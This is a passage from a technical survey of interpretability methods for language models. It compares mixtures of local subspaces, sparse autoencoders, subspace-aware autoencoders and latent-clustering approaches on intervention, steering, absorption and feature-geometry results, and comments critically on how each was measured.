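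The two figures come from different labelling procedures. For an autoencoder, a language model labelled each active latent as relevant or irrelevant to the token in its context, based on the latent's existing description. A mixture has only two terms, the centroid and the local offset. The centroid was described using the contexts most typical of its region. For the offset, graduate students looked at the ten contexts with the most similar local coefficients and the ten with the least similar. They accepted the offset if the token shared a concept with the most similar contexts that was weak or absent in the least similar ones. The students never had to describe what each direction means, whereas an autoencoder latent with a poor automatic description would fail even if its activations were coherent.

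Weighting by length also favors the mixture. If a centroid has length 9 and the offset has length 3, an interpretable centroid alone guarantees a share of at least 0.75. Part of the centroid's length may come from the overall mean of the activation vectors. An autoencoder usually stores that mean in its constant vector b, which the formula does not count as a term. The comparison shows that a mixture gives a person much less to read, but the difference between 0.96 and 0.29 probably overstates the difference in interpretability.

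### Finding variables the network uses

The next test used a benchmark in which a researcher copies part of one activation vector into another and checks whether the network's answer changes as intended. One task was RAVEL, which tests whether this can change one attribute of a city without changing others. The other task used multiple-choice questions, where the variable to copy is the position of the right answer.

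A supervised procedure chose which parts of each mixture, PCA or autoencoder to copy. The table also includes two fully supervised methods. Desiderata-based masking selects from the network's own units, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions to copy. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Task | PCA | Autoencoder | Mixture | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
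| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | Multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | Multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixtures beat the autoencoders on all eight lines, by 4 to 15 points, while DAS beat the mixtures on six. But Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures for this test on the benchmark's training prompts, whereas the autoencoders were trained on general text. For RAVEL, these mixtures had only 25 or 50 regions, so some regions could correspond to a continent. This may be why regions did well here even though Rumbelow's general-purpose partition had done worse than no intervention.

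The RAVEL gains don't depend on combining regions with local directions. When the researchers copied only centroids on Gemma, the scores barely changed (86, 64 and 59). A single factor analyser for the whole layer, with no regions, also matched the mixture.

On multiple choice, by contrast, Gemma's accuracy fell from 80% to 39% with only the centroids, and a single factor analyser reached 35%. The position of the answer therefore depends on variation within regions. Shafran and colleagues take the single factor analyser's failure as support for local structure, but PCA also has no regions and scored 78%. The single factor analyser may have failed because it had at most 50 directions, only as many as one region of the mixture.

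### Steering towards a place

To steer a model, the researchers moved an activation vector part of the way to a centroid:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu_k$$

Each model continued the words "I think that", and another language model rated how well the text expressed the target concept and how fluent it was. The mixtures' median score was roughly double that of sparse autoencoders on Gemma and about a third higher overall on Llama, despite a poor result on layer 8. The mixtures also beat difference-in-means in most settings. Adding more regions did not consistently help. Prompting and ReFT-r1, a direction trained with labelled examples, did better than all of these methods.

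The target position mattered, as it had in Rumbelow's intervention on harmful prompts. Moving the activation vector towards a centroid gave an average score of 0.24 out of 2, while adding the centroid to the vector gave 0.12. In the same preliminary test, autoencoder latents added in the usual way averaged 0.195, so the lead from moving towards centroids was smaller for the average than for the median.

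The two methods were also tested on different targets. The mixtures had to produce the themes of their regions, while the autoencoders had to match the descriptions of randomly chosen latents. A broad theme such as film genres may be easier to produce than a narrow one. The mixtures' advantage came from expressing the concept more strongly, and their text was less fluent on Gemma.

### Covering a circle with single directions

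In a mixture, each region has its own subspace. Another approach keeps one dictionary for the whole space but makes each of its elements a subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue for this in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* because some features need more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle.

Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle of radius 1, and an autoencoder uses one latent at a time. It needs 32 latents, each covering an arc of about 11 degrees, to keep the error below 0.1 everywhere. A partition also needs 32 regions to do this, so the latents divide up the circle much as clusters would. Signed coefficients reduce the number of latents to 16, because each latent then covers two opposite arcs. If two latents can be active at once, three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct the circle perfectly.

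Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general lower bound. For a feature with d dimensions and strength t, a dictionary that uses at most k vectors at a time and keeps the error below ε needs at least

$$N \geq C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

vectors when k is smaller than d. The constant C depends on d, k and how much of the sphere the feature's values cover. With k = 1, halving the error at least doubles the bound for a circle (d = 2) and quadruples it for a sphere (d = 3). When k reaches d, however, d vectors are enough, provided that coefficients may be negative.

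Most autoencoders use dozens of latents per token, so the bound alone doesn't force them to split a circle. The sparsity penalty encourages splitting because it is lower for one latent that points straight at an activation vector than for two that add up to it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, with an L1 penalty, a dictionary is never optimal if it has latents to spare but holds only the feature's d perpendicular axes. They conclude that training drives the dictionary into the fine division. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it shows only that some path leads to a lower loss, and the loss can be flat at the start of that path.

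They observed this division when they placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space and trained five common types of autoencoder, each with 256 latents. All five spread each shape over tens to hundreds of latents, with each latent active on a small part of the shape.

### Subspaces as dictionary elements

Their alternative, SASA, arranges the dictionary in groups of r vectors. The encoder computes r coefficients for each group, which may be negative, and keeps the s groups whose coefficient vectors have the largest norms. The loss penalises the nuclear norm of each group rather than individual coefficients. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values of the matrix that maps activation vectors to the group's reconstruction, and penalising it encourages a group to use no more dimensions than it needs. As in the mixtures, only the subspace is determined, not the axes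 within it.

For a single feature whose values cover a sphere evenly, the best solution places the whole feature in one group if the group is large enough and the penalty is not too strong. With several active features, the theory also requires their subspaces to be almost at right angles. For ten active features, no direction in one subspace may have a cosine above 1/19, or about 0.053, with a direction in another. A set of 2,048 six-dimensional features, the size of the SASA dictionary trained on GPT-2 Small, could not meet this limit in the model's 768 dimensions, because at least one pair would have a cosine of 0.085 or more. The guarantee could apply only if there were fewer features or most had fewer dimensions.

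The main experiments compared SASA with autoencoders that others had trained on twice as many tokens. Absorption is the failure described earlier, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one.

| | GPT-2, standard | GPT-2, SASA | Mistral-7B, standard | SASA on Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 million | 150 million | 1 billion | 500 million |
| L0 | 60 | 60 | 285 | 80 |
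| Explained variance | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| Prediction preserved | 98.0% | 97.0% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Mean absorption | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.0% | 18.3% |

On GPT-2, SASA's reconstruction was slightly worse than the standard autoencoder's. This is still a good result, because SASA has less freedom in choosing which latents are active at the same L0. Specifying ten of 2,048 groups takes about 88 bits, while specifying 60 of 12,288 separate latents takes about 543. The table can't show that SASA needs fewer tokens, because the autoencoders also differed in other ways.

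In a fairer test, several types of sparse autoencoder were trained on GPT-2 activations with the same data and number of tokens. SASA had the lowest mean absorption (0.046), followed by TopK (0.114). SASA's latents scored about the same as TopK's on automatic interpretability (0.833 and 0.831), but SASA explained slightly less variance (98.9% and 99.3%).

One group of six vectors responded to days, months, years and seasons. Engels and others, whom Dalili and Mahdavi cite, had found 35 latents for days, months and years in an ordinary autoencoder. The six vectors may not hold the same information as the 35 latents. In GPT-2's raw activation vectors for prompts about time, 14 dimensions captured 90% of the variance, though some of that variance may have nothing to do with time.

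The evidence that this group preserves the circular order of the seasons is also weak. Dalili and Mahdavi fitted a linear map that sends the 12 months to their places on a circle, then averaged the months of each season. With six coordinates and only 12 months, such a map would explain about half the variation in the target positions even if the coordinates were random.

A test without an autoencoder combined clusters and sums more directly. It divided GPT-2's activation vectors into 256 clusters with k-means, found 16 PCA directions in each cluster, and reconstructed new activation vectors from up to 16 of these local subspaces at once. This explained 84% of the variance, compared with 74% for a single PCA with 256 directions. Some advantage was expected, because both methods use at most 256 directions per activation vector but the clustered method draws them from 4,096.

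### Grouping latents by direction

Researchers can also leave the autoencoder unchanged and cluster its latents. If a feature is split among many latents, those latents should point in similar directions. Dalili and Mahdavi joined latents of a Mistral autoencoder whenever the cosine between their dictionary vectors was at least 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster.

This can recover a circle that no single latent represents. If seven weekday latents are evenly spaced around a circle, the cosine similarity is 0.62 between neighbouring days and −0.22 between days two steps apart. The graph joins only neighbouring days, but these links connect all seven.

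To measure redundancy, they divided the number of latents in a cluster by the number of PCA directions that capture 80% of their variance. The median was 1.67 for Mistral and 2.18 for a GPT-2 autoencoder, which they clustered with a different method. As a baseline, perpendicular vectors of equal length, which aren't redundant, score between 1.25 and 1.5. The GPT-2 median is clearly above that range, but the Mistral median is only slightly above it.

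Differences between latents can also represent relations between words, as in the earlier "king" and "queen" analogy. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) ran k-means on the differences between pairs of dictionary vectors from Gemma-2-2B to find such relations, but found mostly noise. They then examined the model's own activation vectors for pairs of related words, where irrelevant properties such as word length obscured the pattern. Once they removed those properties with a method that uses labelled relations, pairs with the same relation formed much tighter clusters.

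### Grouping latents that are active together

Latents can be grouped by how often they are active together, as well as by how similar their directions are. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B to build graphs in which an edge connects two latents that are active on the same token. The weight of an edge is the Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They removed weak edges until no connected cluster had more than 200 latents.

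One cluster in Gemma responds to the word "of" after a quantity. A central latent is active in every case, and others respond to phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". The relative strengths of these latents distinguish intermediate quantities. The "some of" latent is stronger than the "all of" latent for "many of", and weaker for "almost all of". Someone who read each latent's description separately would miss this scale.

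Another cluster, in GPT-2, has five latents that respond to short pieces of text in social-media links. Their combined activity indicates how far a character is from the start of the last part of the link. Clarke and colleagues found examples like these by searching small clusters for ones they could interpret, so the examples may not be typical.

The clusters became smaller and rarer as the dictionaries grew, which fits the earlier account of feature splitting. A Gemma autoencoder with a lower L0 also had a cluster for quantities, but its categories were more separate.

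The choice of similarity measure affects which groups appear. If a central latent is active on 1,000 tokens and a more specific one is active on 100 of them, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.1, so the graph may not connect them. Jaccard similarity also cannot connect latents that replace each other. In the earlier artificial example of absorption, the latents for "starts with S" and "short" are never active together, so their Jaccard similarity is 0, although their directions have a cosine of 0.71.

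Li and colleagues used a coarser measure and found much larger groups. They counted two latents as occurring together if both were active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Using 50,000 documents and about 16,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they computed how strongly each pair's presence was correlated across blocks, then grouped the latents with spectral clustering. They call the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. When they divided the latents into two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers.

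The lobes also occupied different parts of activation space, although the clustering did not use the latents' directions. Li and colleagues compared the lobes with clusters based on the cosine similarity of the dictionary vectors. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations higher than after random shuffling. A classifier could also predict a latent's lobe from its direction, with accuracy 74 standard deviations higher than for random directions.

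These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely the groupings agree, because with 16,000 latents even a weak relationship would be many standard deviations from zero. They also don't show what causes the pattern. The network may place features that occur together close to each other, as the toy model of superposition did when it had too few dimensions. Or the autoencoder may have split general features into many latents with similar directions, which would tend to be active in the same documents.
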